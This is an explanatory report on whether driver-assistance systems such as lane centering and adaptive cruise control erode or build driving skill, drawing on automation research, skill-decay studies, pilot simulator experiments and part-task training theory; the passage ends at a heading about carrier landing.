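# Do driver-assistance systems erode or build driving skill?

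## What counts as losing or gaining driving skill?

Driver-assistance systems perform or support part of the driving task while the driver stays responsible for the car. Some hold a speed and a gap to the car ahead, some steer, and some park. Two lines of research lead to opposite predictions about how these systems affect skill. The first, which goes back to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, predicts that people lose the skills they stop practicing. The second comes from work on part-task training, in which a learner practices components of a task before or instead of the whole. It predicts that handing over part of a hard task can help a person learn it. Both could be right, for different drivers or different systems. Interpreting the experiments requires knowing which parts of driving each system takes over, what "skill" means, and what evidence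 would show that skill has changed.

### What the systems take over

Adaptive cruise control keeps the speed the driver chose and slows the car to hold a gap behind a slower vehicle. It takes over most of the pedal work.

Lane keeping assistance and lane centering assistance are easy to confuse. Lane keeping gives a brief push only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line, while lane centering steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane. A driver with lane keeping still does nearly all of the steering, and so gets nearly all of the practice, but a driver with lane centering may steer very little. Lane centering and adaptive cruise control running together are called partial automation, in which the system controls speed and steering and the driver has to supervise it the whole time.

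Parking assistance helps with one short, slow maneuver. It usually takes over the steering, and in some cars the pedals too. Haptic guidance is more a way of delivering help than a separate product. It applies torque to the steering wheel, or force to a pedal, to push the driver toward a target action. The driver and the system act on the same control at the same time, which engineers call shared control. The driver can feel the push and overrule it.

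The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that grades it from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, and any system only gives warnings or intervenes momentarily. At Level 1 a system continuously handles either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it handles both. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes all three levels with the words "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must be available to take over on request. The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* states that this person is not driving while the feature is engaged. Here, driver assistance means systems up to Level 2.

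An automation level describes the feature engaged at a given moment, not the car. Someone driving a Level 2 car with all assistance switched off is driving manually, and practicing. Researchers also use the labels loosely. In *Assessment of Driving Proficiency When Drivers Utilize Assistance Systems*, Van den Beukel, van Driel and colleagues (2021) give adaptive cruise control as an example of a Level 2 system, although by itself it is Level 1. In *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, Miller (2018) tested an "active lane keeping system" that followed the center of the lane so that participants did not need to steer, which most people would now call lane centering. It is useful to check what each system did before comparing results for systems with the same name.

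About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*. The share varies widely between countries. The market analysts at JATO put it at 35% of new cars in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the UK combined in 2025, up from 22% in 2022. In China, an industry-ministry official put the figure at 70.5% of passenger cars for 2026 so far, as Tang (2026) reported in July for the Xinhua news agency in *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*.

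PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) gives a breakdown by system for the United States, using pooled equipment data from nine carmakers with about 80% of the market. Among model year 2023 cars, 86.3% had lane keeping, 68.2% adaptive cruise control, 53.9% lane centering and 33.8% the Level 2 combination. In 2015 none of the four had reached 5%. These figures show how many cars have the equipment, but what matters for skill is how many miles people drive with it switched on.

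### What there is to be skilled at

Driving researchers commonly follow the Dutch psychologist John Michon in dividing driving into three layers. The lowest is vehicle control, which includes holding a lane, holding a speed, and braking smoothly. The middle layer covers maneuvers such as merging and overtaking, along with anticipating hazards, like noticing that a van two cars ahead is about to stop. The top layer is planning, which includes choosing a route and departure time and deciding whether to set out in the snow.

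Driver assistance works almost entirely on the lowest layer, except for parking assistance, which handles a whole maneuver. It may still affect the middle layer indirectly, because a driver who no longer uses the pedals to match the speed of traffic has less reason to read the traffic closely.

The usual measures lean toward the lowest layer too. The most common is the standard deviation of lateral position, or SDLP, which captures how much a car weaves. A simulator or an instrumented car records the distance x between the center of the car and the center of the lane, N times over a stretch of road, and then

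SDLP = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) ]

where x̄ is the driver's own average position. Because the formula measures spread around that average, a driver who hugs the right-hand line with perfect steadiness scores zero. SDLP measures weaving, and is silent on whether the car is in a sensible place.

Two measures describe the distance to the car in front. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so a gap of 40 meters at 20 meters per second is a headway of two seconds. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if nothing changed. If the follower is closing the same 40-meter gap at 4 meters per second, the time to collision is ten seconds. When both cars travel at the same speed, time to collision is infinite, so Miller cut it off at 20 seconds.

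Workload is the mental effort that driving takes. Miller measured it with a small motor taped to the driver's neck, which buzzed every three to five seconds. Drivers pressed a button when they felt the buzz, and slower presses or more misses indicated a higher workload. They also rated the side tasks they did at the wheel on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand and frustration, that combine into a score from 0 to 100. Workload matters because two drivers can hold a lane equally well while one has far less attention to spare.

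### Why a steady lane position proves little

If SDLP and related measures capture skill, they should distinguish experienced drivers from new ones. Verschoor (2022) tested this in Porsche's moving-base simulator for *Validating a novel set of driving scenarios and measures*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Sixteen inexperienced drivers had held a license for less than three years. Thirteen experienced drivers had held one for more than seven years and had driven at least 10,000 km in the past year. A professional test driver and a former racing driver served as a benchmark. Everyone was told to drive as they normally would for seven laps, the first as practice. The track was a single-lane oval with four right-angle curves of different tightness and stretches where the road narrowed from 3.6 to 2.2 meters.

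Verschoor sorted the measures into driving skill (what a person is capable of, such as precise steering) and driving style (how a person chooses to drive, such as speed). The skill measures did not distinguish the two main groups, experienced and inexperienced drivers, anywhere on the track. Effect sizes (differences between group averages, in standard deviations) ranged from 0.00 to 0.43 for the skill measures in the curves, and from 0.50 to 1.16 for speed and braking. Experienced drivers went faster on the straights and through the narrowings, and they braked harder before the two tightest curves. They also reduced the sideways spread of their gaze in the narrowings, while inexperienced drivers did not. Most other gaze measures showed no consistent difference.

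The likely explanation is that drivers choose their own speed. A more capable driver speeds up until the task is about as demanding as before, so the extra ability goes into speed instead of precision. Consistent with this, participants who took the curves faster also weaved more in them. The two professional racing drivers drove fastest, made the fewest steering corrections, and had a slightly higher SDLP on the straights than the other two groups. Their higher SDLP does not mean that they steer worse than a newly licensed teenager.

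The result does not prove that experience leaves vehicle control unchanged. With groups of 16 and 13, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least a little over one standard deviation, and Verschoor concedes that the sample may have been too small. All the participants worked for Porsche, the experienced group was also older, and some of the "inexperienced" drivers may have had a fair amount of driving experience. Several dozen comparisons will also produce a few differences by chance, but the speed difference appeared on enough parts of the track that chance is a poor explanation for it. The track had no other traffic, so the study did not test hazard perception, the ability that research has most consistently linked to crash risk.

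An SDLP figure means little without the driver's speed. A group that weaves as much as before may have become better or worse if its speed has changed, so finding no difference in SDLP is, alone, weak evidence that skill is intact. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by controlling speed. Miller put a lead car travelling at about 50 mph in front of every participant and told them never to overtake it. Comparing people with their own earlier scores also helps, since drivers differ so much at the outset.

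### Four things that go by the name of deskilling

Deskilling in the strict sense is a lasting decline in a manual skill the driver once had, caused by lack of practice. An example would be a driver who steered competently for twenty years, then used lane centering every day for three years and can no longer hold a lane as well as before with the system off.

If an 18-year-old learns to drive in the same car and ends up steering worse than she would have after the same hours in a plain car, the difference is forgone learning rather than lost skill. A licensing test may not reveal it. Candidates in the Dutch practical test may use any assistance system except automated parking, as van den Beukel and colleagues reported in 2021, and examiners judge the overall result whether or not a candidate uses one.

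A driver who switches off lane centering after an hour on the motorway may wander in the lane for the next few minutes. This is a carry-over effect, a change in manual driving just after assistance ends. It can be dangerous, though it may soon pass.

Inattention while the system is on is not a change in skill, since a driver who looks at a phone because the car is steering itself may hit something with his abilities intact. Under the SAE standard, he is still the driver even when he neglects the role. How people drive with a system on is also weak evidence of its lasting effect on their skill. Van den Beukel and colleagues had 12 young drivers drive on Dutch motorways for about 40 minutes with adaptive cruise control and about 40 without, while assessors rated them on 29 aspects of safe driving. With the system on, the drivers did worse at lane changes they started themselves and sometimes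 better at adjusting to other people's maneuvers, such as merging. These results are not evidence that the drivers had become better or worse at driving without the system.

Public discussion and some papers conflate these four, although their remedies have little in common. More manual practice might help with deskilling and forgone learning, but it would not help a driver who is looking at a phone.

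### A test that can tell them apart

The first requirement is to test drivers with the system switched off, both before and after the period of assisted driving. Without the earlier score, a driver whose skill has declined looks the same as one who never improved.

A before-and-after comparison is still not enough, because people also change during a study as they get used to the simulator, learn the road or get bored. Miller's design deals with this well. All 48 participants did eight drives of about 20 minutes each over three days within a week. Thirty, chosen at random, drove manually twice, then four times with the steering system on, then manually twice more. The other 18 drove manually all eight times, which showed how much scores changed through familiarity alone.

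The control group has to drive without assistance, since that is the realistic alternative for most people. If the control group didn't drive at all, the study would compare assisted practice with no practice, and almost any assistance would appear to build skill.

Miller's schedule could not show whether a change lasts, because the last assisted drive and both of the manual drives after it took place on the same day, with ten-minute breaks. That schedule suited a study of carry-over effects, but a claim about deskilling or forgone learning needs a second test after days or weeks.

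This example, **with invented numbers**, shows how much the verdict depends on these choices. Two groups of beginners practice for ten hours, one with lane centering and one without. Everyone then takes the same unassisted test at a fixed 80 km/h and retakes it a month later, without driving in between. The scores are SDLP in centimeters, so lower is steadier.

| Group (invented data) | Before practice | Right after | One month later |
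|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced with lane centering | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| Practiced manually | 40 | 28 | 29 |

Someone who looked only at the first row would report that lane centering teaches people to steer, since the group improves on its own baseline by 7 cm. But the manual group improved by 11 cm over the same period. The effect of assistance is the difference between the two changes:

(33 − 40) − (29 − 40) = −7 + 11 = 4 cm

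These beginners are 4 cm less steady than manual practice would have made them. They had little skill to lose, so the 4 cm is learning they missed rather than skill they lost. Testing only on the last day of practice would have shown a gap of 8 cm. Over the month before the retest, the assisted group recovers 3 cm as a carry-over effect wears off, and the manual group gets 1 cm worse through forgetting. If the assisted group had scored 26 at the retest, ahead of the manual group's 29, that would have been a real gain from assistance.

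The same design can detect deskilling in experienced drivers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both groups start at 22 cm, and that after a year the manual group is still at 22 while the daily users of lane centering are at 27. If the users still score 27 a month later, they have lost skill. If they are back at 22, the effect may have been only carry-over, or they may have lost some skill and quickly relearned it. Students in a simulator study can be asked not to drive for a month, but commuters will keep driving, some of it manually, which gives them a chance to relearn. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to record how much the commuters drove by hand during that month.

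## Why would assistance erode skill?

The argument that assistance erodes skill comes from industrial plants. By the early 1980s, engineers were automating the plants' normal operation and leaving human operators to deal with anything abnormal. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement weakens the skills of the operators it relies on. Her paper reports no experiment of its own, but people who write about automated driving still start from it.

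### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the system and taking over if it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, the output rises smoothly and settles after a few actions. The operator knows how large a correction to make and when, and doesn't have to wait to see the effect of each one. An inexperienced operator overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use and that this sense of size and timing suffers most. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore control the plant like a beginner. The expert will also have trouble telling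 whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy input, and the extra corrections add to their workload.

The timing makes this worse, because operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge reasoned that the operator should be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average at that moment, but that automation has made him less skilled and more heavily loaded.

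Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a plant works only by controlling it and seeing what happens. When she wrote, the people monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand. She reported "some concern" that the new systems depended on those old skills, which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have.

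The expert whose skills have faded is an example of deskilling, and the later generation that never developed them is an example of forgone learning. Bainbridge also described a largely separate problem: an operator who has to take over at once doesn't know what the process is doing, however skilled he is. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A driver who looks up from a phone just as lane centering switches off has the same problem.

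Her evidence that manual skill fades was thin. She cited studies that compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but none that followed operators as their practice lapsed, and she stated the deterioration itself as fact. If she was right that skill fades, most of the rest of her argument follows, including what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely intervene. But her argument does not establish how fast skills fade or whether they all fade in the same way.

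### From control rooms to cars

Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Donald Norman applied the argument to cars in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016). They expected it to take some time to overcome the obstacles to fully autonomous cars, and manufacturers were already producing partly automated ones. In the meantime, people would own cars that handle some of the driving and need a competent driver for the rest.

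Bainbridge's argument applies fairly easily to driving. Lane centering steers on a well-marked motorway, where steering is easy, and hands control back when it can no longer detect the lane, which may happen on a curve in heavy rain. The driver must then judge how far to turn the wheel and how soon, which takes the sense of size and timing that Bainbridge described. That sense may have weakened after months of letting the car steer, and a teenager whose first car has lane centering may never have developed much of it.

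The UK transport-safety group PACTS (2023) distinguishes acute effects of automation on drivers from chronic ones, such as a decline in skill after long use, and notes that both have occurred in aviation. Its example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Inconsistent airspeed readings had disrupted the autopilot, and accounts of the crash attribute it partly to the pilots' errors in resuming control. The case closely resembles Bainbridge's description, but it is impossible to tell from a crash whether the pilots had lost a skill, had never learned it, or were too startled to use it.

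*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) also applies Bainbridge's argument to drivers, and looks to aviation for remedies. The cars it considers go beyond driver assistance as defined here, since the driver may read a book until the system prompts them to help. Someone who reads for most of a journey gets much less practice than someone who supervises lane centering, so predictions about drivers of these cars may not hold for drivers who use assistance.

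### How fast do unused skills fade?

Psychologists were studying the loss of unused skill long before Bainbridge wrote. The early ones often experimented on themselves. One practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another learned to type in five months of daily practice, then tested himself 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Tatel (2023) recounts in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that these experimenters typically performed worse after the break than before it, but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

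In 1998 Arthur and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how much skill people lose without practice, a meta-analysis that pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. They measured loss in standard deviations, so a loss of 1 takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the original group. People lost almost nothing within a day and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. Longer breaks generally went with larger losses (the correlation between the length of the break and the change in performance was −0.51).

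These figures are a poor guide to steering. About half the data points came from breaks of a week or less and only 2% from breaks of over a year, and some of the tasks were barely physical, such as memorizing nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only tasks that involved a motor skill. After a break of up to a week, accuracy on those tasks had fallen by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 in Arthur and colleagues' data for breaks of one to seven days. For breaks of more than a year, Tatel found a larger loss than Arthur and colleagues did, about 2.5 standard deviations, but this was based on only seven data points.

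A much bigger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), grew out of this work and pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. Its "procedural skills" are learned skills that involve movement, so steering would count.

| How the studies scored performance | Further loss per month without use (standard deviations) | Time until half the gains from training were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | about 6.5 months |
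| Speed | 0.06 | about 13 months |
| A mixture of both | 0.06 | about 11 months |

The studies compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a break, so the skills were mostly new. Most drivers have steered for years, and those who use lane centering on the motorway still steer by hand in town. The first row therefore doesn't mean that drivers who hand over the steering lose half of their steering skill in little more than six months.

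The length of the break also explains little of the variation in skill loss. In Tatel's analysis, it accounted for about 14% of the variation among the accuracy results and 5% among the speed results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 111 effects from research relevant to workplace training, reports a moderate overall loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between loss and time away.

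How long a skill lasts without practice may depend partly on how thoroughly people learned it. Practice that continues after performance has stopped improving, which psychologists call overlearning, makes a skill last longer. A review of retention research by the US research organization MITRE (2021) describes an experiment with a tracking task, in which a person continuously corrects an error as it appears. Rehearsal during a break from the task helped people who had trained for eight days or less, but made no difference for those who had trained for ten. If ten days of training can make a tracking skill that durable, twenty years of driving should do the same for keeping a car in its lane.

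How much a skill fades without practice also depends on the kind of task. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarizes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. According to that summary, the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and work the controls held up surprisingly well if they had learned these skills well to begin with, but their ability to recall the steps of a procedure, do mental calculations, picture the aircraft's position and recognize abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

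A likely reason is that a continuous task keeps providing cues for what to do next. A driver who sees the car drift left knows which way to steer, and the result of that correction guides the next one. In a procedure made up of separate steps, finishing step four does not necessarily bring step five to mind, and someone who leaves it out may see no sign that anything is missing. First aid is this kind of skill, and in one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had certified.

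### A tracking task after months away

Outside driving research, the experiment closest to lane keeping comes from Delft University of Technology. In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) trained 38 novices, almost all students, and retested them up to six months later. They chose novices because working pilots cannot stop flying for six months.

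Participants sat in a stationary simulator and watched a line, representing the horizon, that tilted and moved up and down unpredictably behind a fixed aircraft symbol. Using a sidestick, they had to cancel both movements at once. The tilt corresponds to the aircraft's roll and the up-and-down movement to its pitch. Each run lasted 90 seconds, and everyone did 25 runs a day for four days, or two and a half hours of practice in total. The score for each direction was the root mean square of the error e, measured in degrees at N moments during the run:

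RMS = √[ Σ eᵢ² / N ]

Unlike SDLP, this measures error from the target, so someone who held the aircraft perfectly steady but five degrees off would score five.

Over the four days, the average error in pitch fell from between 3.5 and 5.8 degrees, depending on the group, to 1.3 degrees. The average error in roll fell from between 5.6 and 7.1 degrees to about 1.8. Wijlens and colleagues then formed three groups matched on performance. Thirteen people came back once, after six months. Another 13 came back after three and six months, and the remaining 12 after two, four and six.

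At each group's first retest, the error had risen by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll. The increase was statistically significant in every group but small compared with what people had learned, at about 5% of the original improvement in pitch and 13% in roll. Participants had leveled off sooner in pitch during training and so had overlearned it more, which probably explains why they kept more of it.

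Wijlens and colleagues expected the skill to hold up at first and then decline at an increasing rate. Instead, people who first came back after six months were not significantly worse than those who came back after two months, which suggests that most of the loss happens early and that skill then levels off. The evidence for that pattern is not strong, because with a dozen people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Wijlens and colleagues call for at least twice as many participants.

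The lost skill also came back quickly. To measure how quickly, they fitted a learning curve to the error y on run i:

y(i) = pₐ + (1 − F)ⁱ (p₀ − pₐ)

Here p₀ is the error at the start, pₐ is the error at which the person eventually levels off, and F is the share of the remaining gap that each run closes. For the group that stayed away for the full six months, F in pitch was 0.065 during training and 0.226 at the retest, so halving the remaining gap took about ten runs in training and fewer than three at the retest. Roll improved less, from about 15 runs to between nine and ten.

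After two months away, five runs (seven and a half minutes of practice) brought people back to a level not significantly different from the end of training. After three months, five runs were not enough. The experiment does not settle whether refreshers help. Wijlens and colleagues lean towards short, frequent ones, but the group that had a refresher at three months did worst at six months, even compared with people who had had no refresher, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

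The result is mildly reassuring for drivers, because people with only two and a half hours of practice kept most of a demanding control skill after months of not using it at all. But the experiment covers only the lowest layer of driving, since participants never had to decide where to go or notice that something was about to happen.

### What happened to airline pilots

Airline pilots have worked with this kind of automation for decades. Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, in a full simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next.

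To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand with an autothrottle and a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), and with neither autopilot nor flight director. Eleven of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but only two said they ever switched everything off to keep their skills sharp.

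The pilots still flew well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. The one clear difference came in the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. The pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and 2 of 32 when they flew without them. Lost hand-flying skill cannot explain why they did worse with more help. Casner and colleagues suspected that similar errors during the arrival came from the autothrottle, or from the pilots' understanding of how it behaves when the autopilot is off.

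The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons and a paper chart, a skill they had all learned early in their training but none had kept up.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
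| Finding the point at which to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through the whole sequence without any of the errors Casner and colleagues counted. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, as the first two rows show. They had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next, jobs the computer normally does for them.

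Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times.

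This is the best evidence that automation erodes some skills more than others, but it falls well short of the test set out earlier. Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots' years with automation and no comparison group who had flown without it, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing a misleading airspeed indicator. Most of the pilots also still did some hand-flying, while none did any beacon navigation, so some of the gap between the two kinds of skill may reflect practice rather than a greater tendency of cognitive skills to fade. The 1971 study helps separate these explanations, because its pilots stopped flying altogether and the same gap appeared.

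About every two minutes during the flights, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots retain the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if they let their minds wander. That may be right, but pilots who were inattentive during the test would probably make more errors whatever their habits over the previous ten years. The correlations are also imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots.

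Hand-flying skills also declined somewhat. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had already found signs of this in a 2010 study of how airline pilots' handling relates to their recent flying experience. Casner and colleagues describe the deficits in both studies as a degree of "rustiness" that led to few operationally significant errors.

### What this predicts for drivers

An experienced driver who uses lane centering every day should keep nearly all of his ability to hold a lane. It is a continuous task, he has overlearned it, and he still practices it on every road where the system is off. His ability to hold a speed and a following gap with the pedals should last for the same reasons. At most, his steering corrections might be slightly too large or too late when he switches the system off, and he should recover quickly. Simulator studies have looked for this effect in the minutes after assistance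 ends.

Drivers are more likely to lose the skill of parking. Parallel parking is a sequence of steps, in which the driver has to know where to start, when to turn the wheel and when to straighten it. Many drivers do it only occasionally, and parking assistance can take away nearly all of that practice, whereas lane centering takes away only some of the practice of steering. A driver who lets the car park itself for three years gets almost no practice at the procedure, much like a pilot who has not tuned a radio beacon since flight school.

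The skills in the middle layer of driving, such as noticing that traffic ahead is about to slow, seem more like the pilots' navigation than their hand-flying. No Level 2 system officially takes over these driving skills, because the driver is supposed to keep watching the road, so whether they fade should depend on whether the driver actually watches. If Casner and colleagues are right about wandering minds, two people with the same car and mileage could end up with quite different skills. Tests of steering alone could also miss a noticeable decline in a driver's ability to anticipate trouble.

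It is less clear that assistance erodes emergency skills than Bainbridge's argument suggests. She was right that people need the most skill when something has gone wrong, but hardly anyone practices swerving around an obstacle or correcting a skid, even without assistance, so lane centering takes away little of that practice. It could still do harm indirectly if emergency maneuvers depend on an everyday feel for the car and assistance slightly weakens that feel.

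New drivers are the biggest concern, because the reassuring findings in this research all apply to people who had first learned the skill well. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if pilots get less basic training in hand-flying. In the Delft experiment, participants lost more skill at controlling roll, where they had taken longer to reach a plateau. A driver with 20 hours at the wheel has not overlearned anything, and assistance could slow his learning and make what he has learned easier to lose.

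### Where drivers differ from pilots

Researchers at Macquarie University point out in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that pilots may have several minutes to detect a problem, diagnose it and take manual control, while drivers have seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30 meters every second. A pilot who is rusty for the first half-minute may lose some altitude and regain it, but a driver who makes similarly small errors in a narrow lane may hit something. So the fact that rustiness rarely led to serious errors in a 747 is only limited reassurance about drivers.

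Other differences favor the driver. Bainbridge noted that some processes can shut down when they fail, while an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable. A car is somewhere in between, since a driver who feels unable to cope can often slow down or pull over. Most drivers also get far more regular manual practice than researchers who study disuse assume. Tatel makes this point about drivers in general, and contrasts them with people who give up motorcycling and return to it years later. Returning riders do perform worse than those who never stopped, although they may have been weaker riders all along.

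Pilots and drivers differ most in training and testing. Airlines select their pilots, train them to a set standard, and retest them throughout their careers. Most drivers pass one test, often as teenagers, and nobody checks their driving again for decades. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) discusses minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars.

Drivers therefore start with less skill, and their skill varies more. On the evidence about overlearning, the weaker ones should lose more. Retesting gives an airline a chance to notice that a pilot's skills have slipped, although it doesn't guarantee that pilots keep them. The 747 pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in their recurrent training handled the failures no better than the rest. A driver whose parking or anticipation has slipped may not find out until the assistance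 is unavailable, for instance in a rental car.

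## Why would assistance build skill?

Assistance may help a beginner learn by giving her less to do at once. On her first busy road she has to steer, hold a speed, check her mirrors and read the signs all at the same time, and she may be too overloaded to learn much from any of it. If the car controls the speed, she can concentrate on steering. Driving instructors with a second set of pedals do much the same for their pupils. The prediction that assistance erodes skill rests on counting everything the car does as missed practice, which may be a mistake for a driver who would have learned little from doing it all herself.

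Training researchers call this part-task training and have studied it for more than sixty years, mostly for pilot training. How well it works depends heavily on how the trainer divides the task, and adaptive cruise control divides driving in the way that has produced the poorest results.

### Three ways to divide a task

The usual classification comes from a 1985 review by Dennis Wightman and Gavan Lintern, who studied flight simulators for the US Navy. They distinguished segmentation, fractionation and simplification.

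Segmentation separates stages that normally come one after another. *Transfer between training of part-tasks in complex skill training* (Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink, 2002) gives parallel parking and joining a motorway as driving examples. Each has a clear start and end, so a learner can practice it apart from the rest of the drive. She can also divide it further, for example by practicing straightening up beside the curb before she attempts the whole parking maneuver.

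Fractionation separates components that a driver normally handles at the same time, such as steering and speed control. A pupil who steers while the instructor works the pedals is practicing a fraction of the task, and so is a driver who steers with adaptive cruise control on.

Simplification keeps the whole task but makes it easier. A learner who drives slowly around an empty car park still has to steer, brake and look where she is going, but she has more time for each and fewer obstacles to avoid.

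The learner eventually has to recombine the parts, and Roessingh and colleagues describe three schedules for doing so. Suppose the parts are steering, speed control and mirror checks. In pure part training, she practices each one alone and then all three together. In progressive part training, she practices steering, then speed control, then the two together, then mirror checks, then all three together. In cumulative part training, she practices steering, then steering with speed control, then all three, without practicing the later parts alone. If the parts are consecutive stages of a task, a trainer can also work backward, teaching the last stage first and then adding the earlier ones before it.

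All of these schedules end with practice of the whole task. A driver who leaves adaptive cruise control on for every trip practices one part for years and never practices the whole, so even if part-task training works well, he is doing only the first half of it.

### What a learner does with spare attention

The case for dividing a task rests on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Wada (2019) explains in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* that a trainee needs some working memory to move new knowledge into long-term memory, and that an overloaded trainee loses much of what she was supposed to learn. The difficulty of the task takes up part of her capacity, and distractions and confusing instructions take up more, so assistance that makes the task easier leaves more capacity for learning.

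This reasoning, known as cognitive load theory, predicts larger benefits for beginners and for hard tasks. An experienced driver on an easy road already has spare mental capacity, so freeing more should not help them learn.

But the freed capacity builds skill only if the learner uses it to learn. A learner whose car controls the speed may watch how the front of the car follows the curve, or she may talk to her passenger. Help that prevents mistakes can also make people less engaged. Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, a report on training methods for the US Army, recognized both effects and declined to predict which would be larger. They also cite earlier findings that highly structured training can improve people's scores during practice but fail to help them, or even hurt them, when they apply the skill elsewhere. A beginner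 who steers neatly with cruise control on may therefore have learned less than she seems to have.

Part-task training also depends on choosing the right parts. Goettl and Shute (1996), in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, describe the underlying assumption that a complex skill consists of basic skills plus strategies for organizing them, and that fluency in the basic skills improves performance on the whole task. Time spent drilling a skill that the whole task hardly uses is wasted, and fluency in the basic skills won't help much if organizing them is the hard part.

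### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the effect of practice under one condition on performance under another. Researchers often measure it by how much whole-task practice people save. Let C be the time that a control group needs to reach a set standard without any part practice, E the time that another group needs after part practice, and P the length of that part practice. Then

percent transfer = 100 × (C − E) / C

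transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) / P

In a hypothetical example, beginners need 10 hours of unassisted driving to reach a standard. Beginners who first spend 4 hours steering while the car controls the speed then need only 7 hours of unassisted driving.

percent transfer = 100 × (10 − 7) / 10 = 30%

transfer effectiveness ratio = (10 − 7) / 4 = 0.75

Part practice clearly taught these beginners something, since it reduced the unassisted driving they needed by 30%, from 10 hours to 7. But each hour of part practice saved only three-quarters of an hour, so with 4 hours of it they spent 11 hours in total, one more than if they had driven unassisted from the start.

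Practice with a ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile. An hour in a cheap simulator may be worth buying even if it replaces only half an hour in an aircraft, and assisted practice may be safer than unassisted practice for a learner in her first week. The benefit also depends on whether assisted hours replace manual driving or add to it. A nervous learner who would otherwise have stayed at home gains the equivalent of three manual hours from four assisted ones.

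Goettl and Shute distinguish transfer from differential transfer. Transfer compares the part-task group's first attempts at the whole task with the control group's first attempts. Differential transfer compares the groups after equal total practice, and part practice beats whole practice only if differential transfer exceeds 100%. In most of the disappointing results in this field, the training taught people something, but less than they would have learned by spending the same time on the whole task.

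### Learning to land on a carrier

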